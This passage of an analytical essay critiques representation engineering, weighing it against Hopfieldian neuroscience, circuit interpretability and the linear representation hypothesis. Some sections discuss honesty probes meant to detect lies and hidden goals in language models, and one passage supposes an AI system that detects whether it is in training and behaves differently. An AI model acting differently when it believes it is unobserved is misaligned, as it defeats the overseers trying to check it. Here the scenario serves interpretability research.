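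Hendrycks and Woodside stated in 2022 that networks are complex and that analyzing parts is not enough. Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, extends both points to the societies in which AI systems operate. The 2023 paper introduced the claims about levels and representations, as well as the claim about control, at least as it applies to the inside of a network.

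The wording about regularity comes from the 2025 essay, which says Gell-Mann recommended that scientists "operate at the level of most invariances", meaning patterns that stay the same when details change. The essay presents this as a quotation from *The Quark and the Jaguar*, but it may be a paraphrase. The supposed quotation ends with "generalizable rules that apply at the level of these phenomena", a phrase that also appears in the 2023 paper, where Zou and colleagues are summarizing Gell-Mann in their own words. "These phenomena" refers back to the previous sentence in the paper but has nothing to refer to in the quotation. The advice is still close to Gell-Mann's view that each level has its own laws, although "most invariances" adds a way of ranking the levels.

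Experiments can test whether representations are the most regular level, and the results so far are mixed. Several models arrange emotions from unpleasant to pleasant in much the same way, which is the kind of regularity the argument depends on. For honesty, however, Natarajan and colleagues found no single direction that worked well on all ten of their datasets.

### Diversifying and scaling down

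In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside advised the field not to rely on a single line of research, because if many factors multiply together to determine how safe AI is, neglecting one of them is like multiplying by zero. They complained that safety researchers had focused too much on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They presented their own approach as a complement to existing work. In 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that the field should "scale down" the resources it gives to mechanistic interpretability and assume, when planning strategy, that it will not succeed.

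The two recommendations do not strictly conflict. A field can keep a diverse range of research and still put less into an approach that has done badly. Hendrycks and Hiscott rest much of their case on the field's track record and do not ask researchers to stop all circuit work. The 2022 post also warned that diversification is no excuse for funding useless ideas. The 2025 advice is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper's call for staircases, because researchers who expect work at the bottom to fail have little reason to build toward it from the top.

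The comparison with investment is imperfect because investors diversify to make their returns less variable, and many will accept a lower average return in exchange. Someone trying to minimize the chance of a catastrophe has no such reason to accept a worse average result. For that person, whether to add another circuit researcher depends on how many there already are and what one more would be likely to find.

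## How closely does it match the Hopfieldian view of the brain?

Zou and colleagues borrowed their focus on representations from neuroscience. In a 2021 article, Barack and Krakauer described two ways of explaining thought. The Sherringtonian view explains it by specific neurons and their connections, and the Hopfieldian view, which they prefer, by the activity of whole populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view and modeled representation engineering on the Hopfieldian one.

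### What the two views disagree about

The physiologist Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing connections from neuron to neuron. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network could compute through the combined activity of its units. His model, known in machine learning as a Hopfield network, stores memories as stable patterns. Zou and colleagues warn against confusing the Hopfieldian view with these networks, since the view concerns populations of neurons in general. But the view does keep one of Hopfield's ideas, as Barack and Krakauer describe a representation as a basin of attraction, a region where activity tends to settle.

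Both views accept that neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about which come first in an explanation. Barack and Krakauer illustrate this with a ball breaking a window. The speed of the ball and the brittleness of the glass explain why the window broke, so they are first-level explainers. The throw and the glass's molecular structure are second-level explainers, because they explain the speed and the brittleness. A full account needs them, but they explain the break only indirectly.

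Sherringtonians treat neurons and their wiring as the first-level explainers of thought. Hopfieldians treat them as second-level explainers and put neural spaces first. A neural space has one dimension for each neuron, just as an activation space has one for each number in an activation. Barack and Krakauer compare the views at two levels, the algorithmic level (the procedure) and the implementational level (the physical parts that carry it out):

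| | Sherringtonian view | Hopfieldian view |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic level | Nodes that transform signals and pass them along weighted connections | Representational spaces, with movement within them and transformations between them |
| Implementational level | Specific neurons, circuits and chemical pathways | Neural spaces, measured through the combined activity of many neurons |

Barack and Krakauer support the Hopfieldian view partly with the example of waving. People make the same movement to call for help as to say hello, but the thoughts behind it differ. If each thought needed its own circuit, the brain would need an enormous number of circuits. This is a good argument against tying each thought to its own chain of neurons, but a weaker one against Sherringtonians who say that many neurons share the work. Barack and Krakauer agree that Sherringtonians can say this.

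### Two experiments with monkeys

Their main Sherringtonian example is a series of studies in which monkeys watch a field of moving dots. Most of the dots move at random, but some move together, and the monkey reports the direction of that shared motion by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in a visual area called MT respond to particular directions of motion and send signals to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where other neurons add up the evidence over time. When the activity of these LIP neurons reaches a threshold, the monkey makes its choice. Each step in this account depends on what particular neurons do and where they send their signals.

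The same task also has a Hopfieldian explanation. Many LIP neurons do not accumulate evidence individually, but this accumulation appears in their combined activity. Another group plotted the activity of a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, using one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the monkey's choice. The activity followed different paths depending on what the monkey saw and decided.

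Barack and Krakauer's main example of the Hopfieldian view is a memory task. A monkey sees two pictures, one after the other. After a delay, it must either judge whether a new sequence matches the first or pick the two original pictures, in order, from a set of three. Researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex and estimated the dimensionality of their activity, which is the number of independent ways it could vary. Dimensionality was lower when the monkey made a mistake.

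A small example shows why extra dimensions can help. Suppose an animal should respond when it sees either of two cues but not both. With one number for each cue, it should respond at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not at $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$. No straight line separates the two pairs of points. Now add a neuron that fires only when both cues are present. The four points become

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,0),\quad (1,1,1)$$

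The sum $x + y - 2z$ is 1 for the first two points and 0 for the others, so a simple readout can now give the right answer. In the monkeys, the difference between correct trials and errors disappeared when the researchers left out this kind of nonlinear response to combinations. Barack and Krakauer therefore attribute the mistakes to a property of the population that no single neuron has.

### Where the match is close

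LAT fits the Hopfieldian view well in what it ignores. Researchers record a whole activation without asking what each unit does or how the units connect. They could even rotate the axes of the activation space, so that no number belonged to a single unit, and still get the same readings. The activation $(1,3)$ has a score of 1 along the direction $(1,0)$. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives $(-3,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the score is still 1. For any rotation $Q$,

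$$(Qa)\cdot(Qv) = a\cdot v$$

If the activations were rotated, PCA and the difference of means would both find the same direction as before, rotated in the same way. Barack and Krakauer similarly note that researchers can sample different neurons from a population and still find the same path through its neural space.

Zou and colleagues also adapted a diagram from the 2021 article. Their version shows a language model's activations following different paths when it processes text about pleasant and unpleasant situations. This is the most Hopfieldian picture in their paper, although the reading and steering methods do not use these paths.

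*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes representation engineering as inspired by the Hopfieldian view. It says this view has displaced the emphasis on circuits in much of neuroscience. In 2021, however, Barack and Krakauer wrote that many researchers still held the Sherringtonian view.

The match is also less informative than it looks. Barack and Krakauer point out that a Hopfieldian can describe any circuit as a system moving through a neural space, but that the reverse may not be true. They count this flexibility as a strength, but it also means that a language model would fit a Hopfieldian description even if circuits explained it better.

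### Fixed directions and moving activity

In the Hopfieldian view, thinking is a kind of movement. Population activity follows a path, settles into a basin or passes from one space to another. A reading vector measures only how far an activation lies along one line. Adding it moves every activation by the same amount, so the differences between activations at that layer do not change:

$$(a + 2v) - (b + 2v) = a - b$$

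This shifts the whole space without reshaping it. Some of the other 2023 techniques come closer to the Hopfieldian view. Contrast vectors depend on the input, so they can move different activations in different directions. Sign-dependent addition pushes activations away from a boundary, in a direction that depends on which side they are on, but nothing draws them toward a resting point. Both techniques are also interventions by a researcher, whereas Barack and Krakauer want to explain how a brain moves through its own space.

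A straight line may also be the wrong shape. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes cells in mice that track which way the head is pointing. Their combined activity forms a ring. On a flat ring, the heading $\theta$ would be at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A reading along the first axis would give $\cos\theta$, which is 0 at both 90 and 270 degrees, so it could not distinguish these opposite headings. Two directions would be enough for a flat ring, but the ring in mice twists through more dimensions. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, argues that we should expect curved structures in the brain because its circuits are so nonlinear.

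Some concepts in a language model may still be close to straight lines. Sofroniew and colleagues' map of 171 emotions in Claude is more Hopfieldian than a single vector for desperation, because it shows how a whole family of states is arranged. However, it maps only the positions of these emotions and does not show how the model gets from one to another.

### Transformations and detachable representations

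For Barack and Krakauer, researchers have to find representations, identify the transformations between them, and describe how the brain carries these out. Zou and colleagues say that their approach centers on both representations and transformations, but their methods mostly find representations. For example, if a researcher adds an honesty vector at a middle layer, the later layers turn the altered activation into different words, but the method does not explain how.

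Circuit research sometimes does better on this requirement. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a prompt about Dallas led Claude to "Texas" and then to the capital of Texas, which is an account of one representation turning into another.

Barack and Krakauer also define "representation" more strictly than most neuroscientists, who use the word for any signal that carries information and guides behavior. For Barack and Krakauer, a representation must be about something, be capable of being right or wrong, and combine with other representations. The system must also produce and use it.

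Finally, a representation has to be detachable, meaning that it can occur without its usual cause. Cells that respond to a picture of an airplane meet this requirement only if the same activity also occurs without the picture, such as when a person imagines a flight.

The original honesty experiments do not show that the honesty direction is detachable, because the direction might reflect only the instruction to be honest or dishonest. Steering shows that the model can use the pattern, but in those experiments the researchers added the pattern themselves. The "Texas" pattern is a better example of detachment, because the model produced it from a prompt that mentioned only Dallas, and the model's answer changed when researchers replaced the pattern.

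For honesty, this philosophical requirement is close to a practical one, because an honesty monitor should detect lies that nobody requested. The probe that reused the 2023 contrast data detected such lies little better than chance. The probes in *Telling FIBS* did much better on several hidden-goal models, so a more detachable representation of lying may exist.

### Populations do not settle the dispute

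Zou and colleagues contrast neurons and circuits with the activity of whole populations. Barack and Krakauer reject such a simple contrast. They say Sherringtonians can accept population codes, in which many neurons together carry information, as long as the neurons and their connections remain the first-level explainers. Sherringtonians can even accept low-dimensional patterns if the underlying circuit can explain them.

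Finding an honesty direction spread across thousands of units does not favor either the Hopfieldian or the Sherringtonian view. By Barack and Krakauer's standard, a population pattern counts against the Sherringtonian view only if attempts to explain it by local circuits fail. If they failed for the honesty direction, that would be evidence for the Hopfieldian view, but the 2023 paper does not report such a failure. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that Anthropic's researchers moved from studying individual neurons to groups of neurons in 2023, so studying groups does not distinguish representation engineers from their rivals.

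### Reading and stimulating brain cells

The method of reading a pattern and then stimulating it is also older than the distinction between the two views. Salzman, Britten and Newsome used it in the motion task in 1990. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of research on stimulating the visual cortex, describes their procedure. They recorded from a small cluster of MT cells to find its preferred direction of motion, then stimulated the cluster electrically while the monkey was judging the dots. The monkey's judgments shifted toward the cluster's preferred direction.

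The experiment was part of a larger program. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) found that chemical damage to MT impaired the monkeys' judgments, that its cells were sensitive enough to account for those judgments, and that stimulation could change them. These findings correspond closely to termination, correlation and manipulation, three of the four kinds of evidence that Zou and colleagues recommend. Researchers later found that stimulating LIP affected both the monkeys' decisions and how long they took to make them.

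These experiments make it hard to use steering as evidence for the Hopfieldian view, because both it and the Sherringtonian view predict the shift in the monkeys' judgments. The experiments helped establish the role of MT, the first step in Barack and Krakauer's standard Sherringtonian example. A Sherringtonian can say that the current activated particular cells, which passed the signal along their usual connections, while a Hopfieldian can say that the current moved the population's activity along the axis for motion.

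Steering is more Hopfieldian in scale than stimulation with an electrode, because a steering vector can change every number in an activation, while an electrode affects a local cluster of cells. But the 1990 experiment shows that researchers can read a signal and control behavior through it without first deciding which view is right.

### Attempts to reconcile the views

Neuroscientists were already questioning the dichotomy when Zou and colleagues adopted it. In August 2023 the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) held a workshop on reconciling the two views, which Barack and Krakauer helped organize and spoke at. The workshop abstract, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), says that Hopfieldians had yet to account for the different kinds of neurons or for the circuits that produce representational spaces.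 It leaves open whether the views should merge, the Hopfieldian view should absorb the other, or both should continue.

Barack and Krakauer suggested some compromises. Sherringtonian explanations might work best for older structures such as the spinal cord, and Hopfieldian ones for newer, more flexible parts of the brain. They also wrote that researchers need a theory of how the two kinds of system interact.

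Langdon and colleagues go further and argue that the two approaches are inseparable. Their best example is the fruit fly's sense of direction. Neurons in the fly's brain form a physical ring, and a small patch of activity moves around it as the fly turns. When researchers used light to create a second patch, the first one disappeared. Other researchers mapped the connections between the cells and confirmed a wiring scheme that theorists had proposed more than 20 years earlier. In that scheme, nearby cells excite one another to keep the patch active, and cells with lopsided connections push it clockwise or counterclockwise. In this case, the Hopfieldian ring and the Sherringtonian circuit describe the same system.

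In mice the activity also forms a ring, but the cells are scattered and nobody has found the exact circuit. Different circuits can produce very similar rings, so researchers cannot work out the wiring from the shape of the activity alone. Langdon and colleagues argue that such shapes remain descriptions until researchers link them to causes.

They also show how a circuit could have directions as its nodes. Take a small circuit whose connections are in a matrix $A$, and spread it over a large network. Each node $i$ becomes a direction $q_i$ in the large network's activity space, and these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The large network's connections are then

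$$J = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, q_i q_j^\top$$

If the network is active along $q_j$, its connections produce

$$J q_j = \sum_i A_{ij}\, q_i$$

Activity along one direction therefore drives activity along another, with a strength given by $A$. For example, if $A_{21} = 3$ and every other entry is zero, one unit of activity along $q_1$ produces three units along $q_2$. Neither node has to correspond to a single neuron. Representation engineers look for the directions $q_i$, but they would also need $A$ to explain how one concept affects another.

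This derivation applies to linear networks, and Langdon and colleagues leave open how far it extends to nonlinear ones, which include brains and language models. They report that in a simulated nonlinear network that made decisions, a regression method and a method that fitted a hidden circuit gave different results about how the network represented irrelevant information. When researchers perturbed the network, its behavior supported only the representations found by the circuit method. A direction that correlates with a variable can therefore mislead researchers about how a network uses that variable.

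Researchers have continued working to combine the approaches. *Unifying neural population dynamics, manifold geometry, and circuit structure* (Manoogian, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that relate the shape and movement of population activity to the underlying circuits.

Other critics question how much a Hopfieldian description explains. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes a strong version of the population approach from a weak one. The strong version treats paths through neural space as full explanations, so researchers have little need to identify the parts that produce them. The weak version treats the paths as useful descriptions that can help researchers find a mechanism. Barack and Krakauer are closer to the strong version, but representation engineering needs only the weak one. An honesty monitor could be useful even if a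 circuit better explained what it measures.

*Cellular computation and cognition* argues that single brain cells do far more computing and store far more information than standard neural network models assume. If so, Hopfieldians may be wrong to treat individual neurons as secondary in the brain. The argument is weaker for language models because their artificial units are much simpler than living cells.

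### The Hopfieldian label in later AI research

In *A Hopfieldian View-based Interpretation for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the Hopfieldian view to study chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. They treat a prompt such as "let's think step by step" as a stimulus that activates a population of neurons. They then apply the method of the 2023 paper, using LAT to find the resulting representation and adding the reading vector to the model's activations to control it.

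A few months later, the same group developed the comparison in more detail in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024). They treat the differences between activations with and without the reasoning prompt as "neural populations". They then use PCA to find a "representation space" at each layer, but keep only one component, so each space is a line. They leave attractors and state spaces, two central Hopfieldian ideas, for future work.

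Their method for locating reasoning errors comes closest to using the idea of movement. It follows the activations as the model writes and flags the point at which they leave the representation space. The score at a layer is

$$h \cdot R - \delta$$

where $h$ is the activation, $R$ is the direction and $\delta$ is a threshold, which they set to 10. They interpret a negative score as meaning that the activation is far from the space. But the formula measures how far the activation extends along the line, which is different from its distance to the line. If $R$ is $(1,0)$, the point $(5,0)$ is exactly on the line but scores −5. The point $(12,100)$ is 100 units away from it but scores 2. The method might still find errors, but the Hopfieldian description does not match what it calculates.

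The group also steered models by adding these directions and compared the results with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on a set of math problems was 73.3% with neither method, 74.5% with the prompt and 74.8% with steering. On a task about coin flips, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 90.5% with the prompt but only to 76.4% with steering.

Hu and colleagues emphasize that steering made results less sensitive to the prompt's wording. They tried three wordings and added up the differences in accuracy between each pair. On the math problems, the total was 33.4 points for prompting and 2.6 for steering. Part of the explanation may be that steering sometimes did very little, since a method with almost no effect will give similar results however the prompt is worded. On Llama 2 7B, when the model saw no worked examples, steering changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points on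 all six tasks.

The Hopfieldian view gives these papers a vocabulary and a motivation, but their calculations would be the same without it. A paper that relied more on the view might identify basins in a model's activation space, predict which activations would settle into each one, and test the prediction by pushing an activation across the boundary between two basins.

John Krakauer has since co-written *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which sets a demanding standard for claims of emergence in language models. It argues that such claims require high-level variables that predict a model's behavior while "screening off" its weights and activations, so that someone who knew the variables would gain nothing relevant from those details. It also says that relatively little is known about whether language models contain structures such as manifolds,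 and it does not cite the 2023 paper.

An honesty score would meet this standard if activations with the same score always led to equally honest behavior, however else they differed. The 2023 direction is unlikely to meet it, because obedience strongly affected its score in the bracket test by von Klinski and colleagues.

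## Do the methods follow from those premises?

The five premises are not enough to explain how to build a lie detector. To get from the premises to their procedure, Zou and colleagues have to rule out circuits as a full explanation and then choose something else to study. They choose linear directions named after human traits, so they also have to show that a network behaves regularly at the level of these directions.

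### Networks that survive losing layers

To argue against circuits, Zou and colleagues cite experiments in which networks keep working after losing whole layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image-recognition networks in which each block adds its output to its input, as the layers of a language model do:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

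They trained a network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, and then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Most deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting any one layer from VGG, an older design that passes each layer's output straight to the next, reduced its accuracy to chance.

Writing out two blocks in full shows why:

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

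Information can pass through both blocks, through either one alone, or through neither, which makes four paths. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer cuts it. When Veit and colleagues deleted 10 of the 54 blocks, $2^{44}$ paths remained and the error rate was only about 20%.

Language models can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measured how much every other layer contributed to the original answer. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after they disabled layer 18. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading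 answer, also lowered it less. When they disabled a middle layer, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighboring ones and found that models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Removing the first layer, however, was catastrophic.

Zou and colleagues call findings like these "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition". They have a point, because if a behavior depended on a single chain of parts, removing any part should end it. Circuit researchers also often judge a part's importance by disabling it, which underrates any part that has a backup.

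But a backup is itself a mechanism, and circuit researchers had already found some. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining one. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, different heads took over the copying. The researchers called these "backup" heads and included them in the circuit. They also conceded that redundancy makes complete mechanisms harder to find, and their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests.

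Part of the compensation has an even simpler cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes perhaps 30% of it to the rescaling that a model applies to its final list of numbers. Suppose the list is $(3, 4)$, the model divides it by its length, 5, and a token's score is the sum of the two results, 1.4. Removing a part that contributed $(3, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$, which has length 4, so the score is now 1.0. If the model had still divided by 5, the score would be 0.8. The rescaling has repaired a third of the damage, although no other part has taken over. Rushing and Nanda trace another share of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally erase earlier outputs, and they found that the amount of repair varies greatly between tokens.

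The layer experiments therefore count against the idea that each task has a single circuit with no backup, but not against the idea that circuits have backups. If a network is made of many short paths, each path might also be a circuit. The result can also depend on how researchers disrupt the layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that two layers can look similar when one replaces the other but incompatible when they exchange positions.

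The experiments do not favor directions either. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A direction found at a single layer may therefore include material that the next layer removes, which complicates reading representations as much as tracing circuits.

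### From a higher level to a straight line

Even if studying circuits were hopeless, the premises would imply only that researchers should study something larger, not that the larger thing is a linear direction in activation space. Zou and colleagues give practical reasons for choosing among linear methods, such as whether labels are available and whether the concept is continuous. They subtract paired activations because doing so gave better results in their experiments.

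A straight line is still a sensible first guess for how a model represents a concept, because systems with complicated parts can obey simple laws on a large scale. For small stretches, a steel spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, even though the forces between its atoms are not proportional to the distances between them. Physicists had to stretch springs to find this out, and representation engineers likewise have to test whether a straight line fits a given concept.

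The premises may even give a reason to doubt the methods. Hendrycks and Woodside objected to analyzing a system's parts separately and then combining the results, because parts interact. A researcher who finds one direction for honesty and another for power, then adds both, does something similar with concepts as the parts. The combined effect will equal the sum of the separate effects only if the later layers respond to each direction independently. A researcher who accepts the premises would expect interactions and test for them.

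### The linear representation hypothesis

Support for straight lines comes from other work, on what is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

One argument for it is mathematical and concerns a model's last layer. There, the model scores each possible next token $y$ by multiplying the final activation $h$ by a vector $u_y$ for that token. It follows that

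$$\log\frac{P(\text{king})}{P(\text{queen})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}})$$

The difference between the two token vectors is a direction, and moving $h$ along it changes the odds of "king" against "queen" in a predictable way. This follows from how engineers build language models and doesn't require a theory of complex systems. Lee and colleagues point out that the published proofs cover only the last layer, whereas researchers usually steer at middle layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* includes a looser argument for those layers in its summary of the evidence. Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications and additions, which can handle information stored along straight lines with little distortion, so training may favor storing it that way.

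The experimental evidence is good for some concepts. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. But the result can depend on how they define the concept. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers tried to read the state of the board from a model trained on Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece", as seen by the player about to move, reached 99%.

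Both pairs of labels describe the same board, and a little algebra shows how one can be linear when the other is not. Let $m$ be 1 for a piece belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A piece's color, with 1 for black, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can reproduce this product, so a model that stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions would have no single direction for color. A researcher who tested only for color might conclude that the model did not represent the board clearly. "Honesty" could be the wrong label in the same way, and a researcher could not identify the right one from the advice to study a higher level.

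Some relations seem to have no direction. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. This suggests that the training data partly determines which concepts are represented linearly.

Models also represent some concepts as other shapes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Two of the models use these circles in calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. Other studies found spirals for numbers and, in an older type of network, onion-like layers for a token's position. These findings are counterexamples to the strong hypothesis that every concept is a direction.

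Researchers are still working out what the best-known circle, the days of the week, means. If it represented time continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. When the researchers pushed the activation toward the next day, the model's predicted departure hour for a train hardly changed. They concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A complex-systems theorist could equally accept a line, a ring or seven separate states.

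The weak hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, is very likely true. But one good example is enough to make it true, so it gives little reason to think that any particular concept is a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

### Human traits and contrast pairs

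Zou and colleagues chose to look for honesty, power-seeking and harmfulness largely because these concepts matter for safety. That is a good reason to want a variable for honesty, but it isn't evidence that the model has one.

An article by complexity scientists contains a better argument for human traits. Krakauer and colleagues describe everyday psychology as a successful large-scale theory. People predict one another fairly well by talking about beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about neurons. The same concepts might help a language model predict human writing. The emotion patterns in Claude fit this idea. However, Krakauer and colleagues are writing about humans, and they consider it unproven that language models have a comparable form of understanding.

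The contrast pairs come from ordinary experimental practice. A medical researcher gives one group a drug and another a placebo so that the groups differ in as little else as possible. Using a control condition doesn't require any view about emergence, and someone looking for a circuit can use the same pairs. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they compared sentences about Mary and John with sentences containing three unrelated names.

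### Other conclusions from the same premises

If the premises led to representation engineering, people who share them should tend to adopt it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, starts from very similar premises but reaches a different conclusion. It compares advanced AI systems to ecosystems and argues that their behavior is probably "computationally irreducible", meaning that no simplified model can predict it exactly without computing every intermediate step. In that case, the most efficient way to find out what an AI system will do in some environment is to run it there. The essay explicitly denies that data from inside the system offers a shortcut.

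Like Zou and colleagues, the essay recommends large-scale models and warns against trying to understand everything from the bottom up. Its example of a failed attempt is the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain. But the essay's large-scale models come from game theory and describe how an AI system interacts with its surroundings. Its practical advice is to test systems safely and limit what they can do.

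A commenter on the essay gives the best reply in defense of looking inside AI systems. Nobody can predict every move of AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find that an AI system checks whether it is still in training and behaves differently depending on the answer. Irreducibility rules out exact shortcuts, but a safety team may need only a rough one. This reply makes representation engineering reasonable, but also circuit research, since either might uncover such a check.

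### Finding the right level

The argument needs more than a level that looks convenient. Krakauer and colleagues' standard, that large-scale variables should "screen off" the details beneath them, provides a test. If $a$ is a model's full activation, $z$ is a short list of readings computed from it, and $y$ is the behavior of interest, the standard requires

$$P(y \mid z, a) = P(y \mid z)$$

In other words, the rest of $a$ should not improve the prediction. Temperature and pressure come close to meeting this standard for a gas.

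Averages describe a gas well because its molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules. A neural network is harder to describe this way because training adjusts each of its connections individually. Krakauer and colleagues call the gas a "knowledge-out" system, in which complex structure comes from simple parts, and the network a "knowledge-in" system, which absorbs structure from a complex environment. For networks, they want researchers to describe both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanisms that produce it. On that view, complexity science gives researchers a reason to keep studying mechanisms.

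Their closest example of success is the Othello model, which formed an internal picture of the board from lists of moves. They are hesitant even about this example, because another study found that the picture might be a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they think there is only weak evidence that the model uses the picture.

A large-scale variable should also keep its meaning as circumstances change, just as a thermometer's scale should stay fixed while someone reads it. The title of *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes one way directions could fail this requirement.

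### The risk experiment

Large-scale variables are most convincing when they obey laws of their own. For a fixed amount of gas, pressure, volume and temperature are tied together so tightly that any two of them determine the third. One experiment in the 2023 paper looked for a law of this kind. Zou and colleagues defined the risk of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$\text{Risk}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s' \mid s, a)}\big[\max(0, -U(s'))\big]$$

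Here $s'$ is a possible consequence, $P$ is its probability and $U$ is its utility, or how good it is. The formula counts good consequences as zero and adds up the badness of the rest, weighted by probability. If an action has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth −5, its risk is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

They used LAT to find separate directions for utility, probability and risk in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. A larger model, Vicuna-33B, wrote the five most plausible consequences of each action. The researchers scored each consequence for probability and utility, put the scores into the formula, and took the logarithm of the result because a few values were very large. They then compared this logarithm with the reading along the risk direction and found a clear linear correlation, especially in earlier layers.

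The experiment has merits. The researchers took the formula from the definition of risk instead of fitting it to the data, and they extracted the three directions separately, so the readings were not guaranteed to fit together. Each direction was also reasonably accurate on its own, identifying the correct scenario of two at least 81% of the time.

But utility alone might produce the same correlation. Suppose all five consequences of an action are equally bad, with utility $-u$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the formula gives

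$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i u = u$$

If all five consequences of an action were equally bad, their probabilities would not affect the calculated risk. Real consequences will differ, but those of driving drunk will mostly be bad and those of watering a plant mostly harmless. A direction that measured only unpleasantness could therefore correlate with the calculated risk. To rule this out, researchers could give all five consequences a probability of one fifth and see whether the correlation weakened. Zou and colleagues describe no such comparison.

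The formula also needs information that directions do not provide. Utility must have a true zero, because the formula counts only outcomes below it. If two outcomes score 3 and 1, neither adds to the risk, but if the zero point moves up by 2, they score 1 and −1, and the second one does. Probabilities also need a fixed scale. The researchers treated the probability scores as logits, so a gap of 1 between two consequences makes one about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Doubling the length of the probability vector would raise that factor to about 7.4 and change the calculated risk, even though the vector's direction would stay the same.

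It is also unclear whether LLaMA itself follows this law. Vicuna wrote the consequences, and the researchers did the arithmetic. LLaMA only supplied judgments about pieces of text, and it might judge risk without combining probability with utility. A stronger test would change the model's internal estimate of how bad a consequence is and check whether its risk reading moved by the amount the formula predicts. The correlation was also clearest in earlier layers, which is another reason for caution. In Claude, for example, the readings of fear responded clearly to the Tylenol dose only in later layers.

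The experiment shows that LLaMA's judgments about risk, probability and utility are roughly consistent with one another, but not that the three readings screen off anything. It is still the right kind of experiment for someone who believes the premises, and with better controls it could have provided strong evidence for them.

### A method that needs its theory

Singular learning theory is an example of a tighter connection between theory and method. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to describe models, including neural networks, in which many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. One of its central quantities, the local learning coefficient, measures the effective complexity of a trained network.

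Let $w^*$ be the weights after training, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume typically shrinks like a power of it:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

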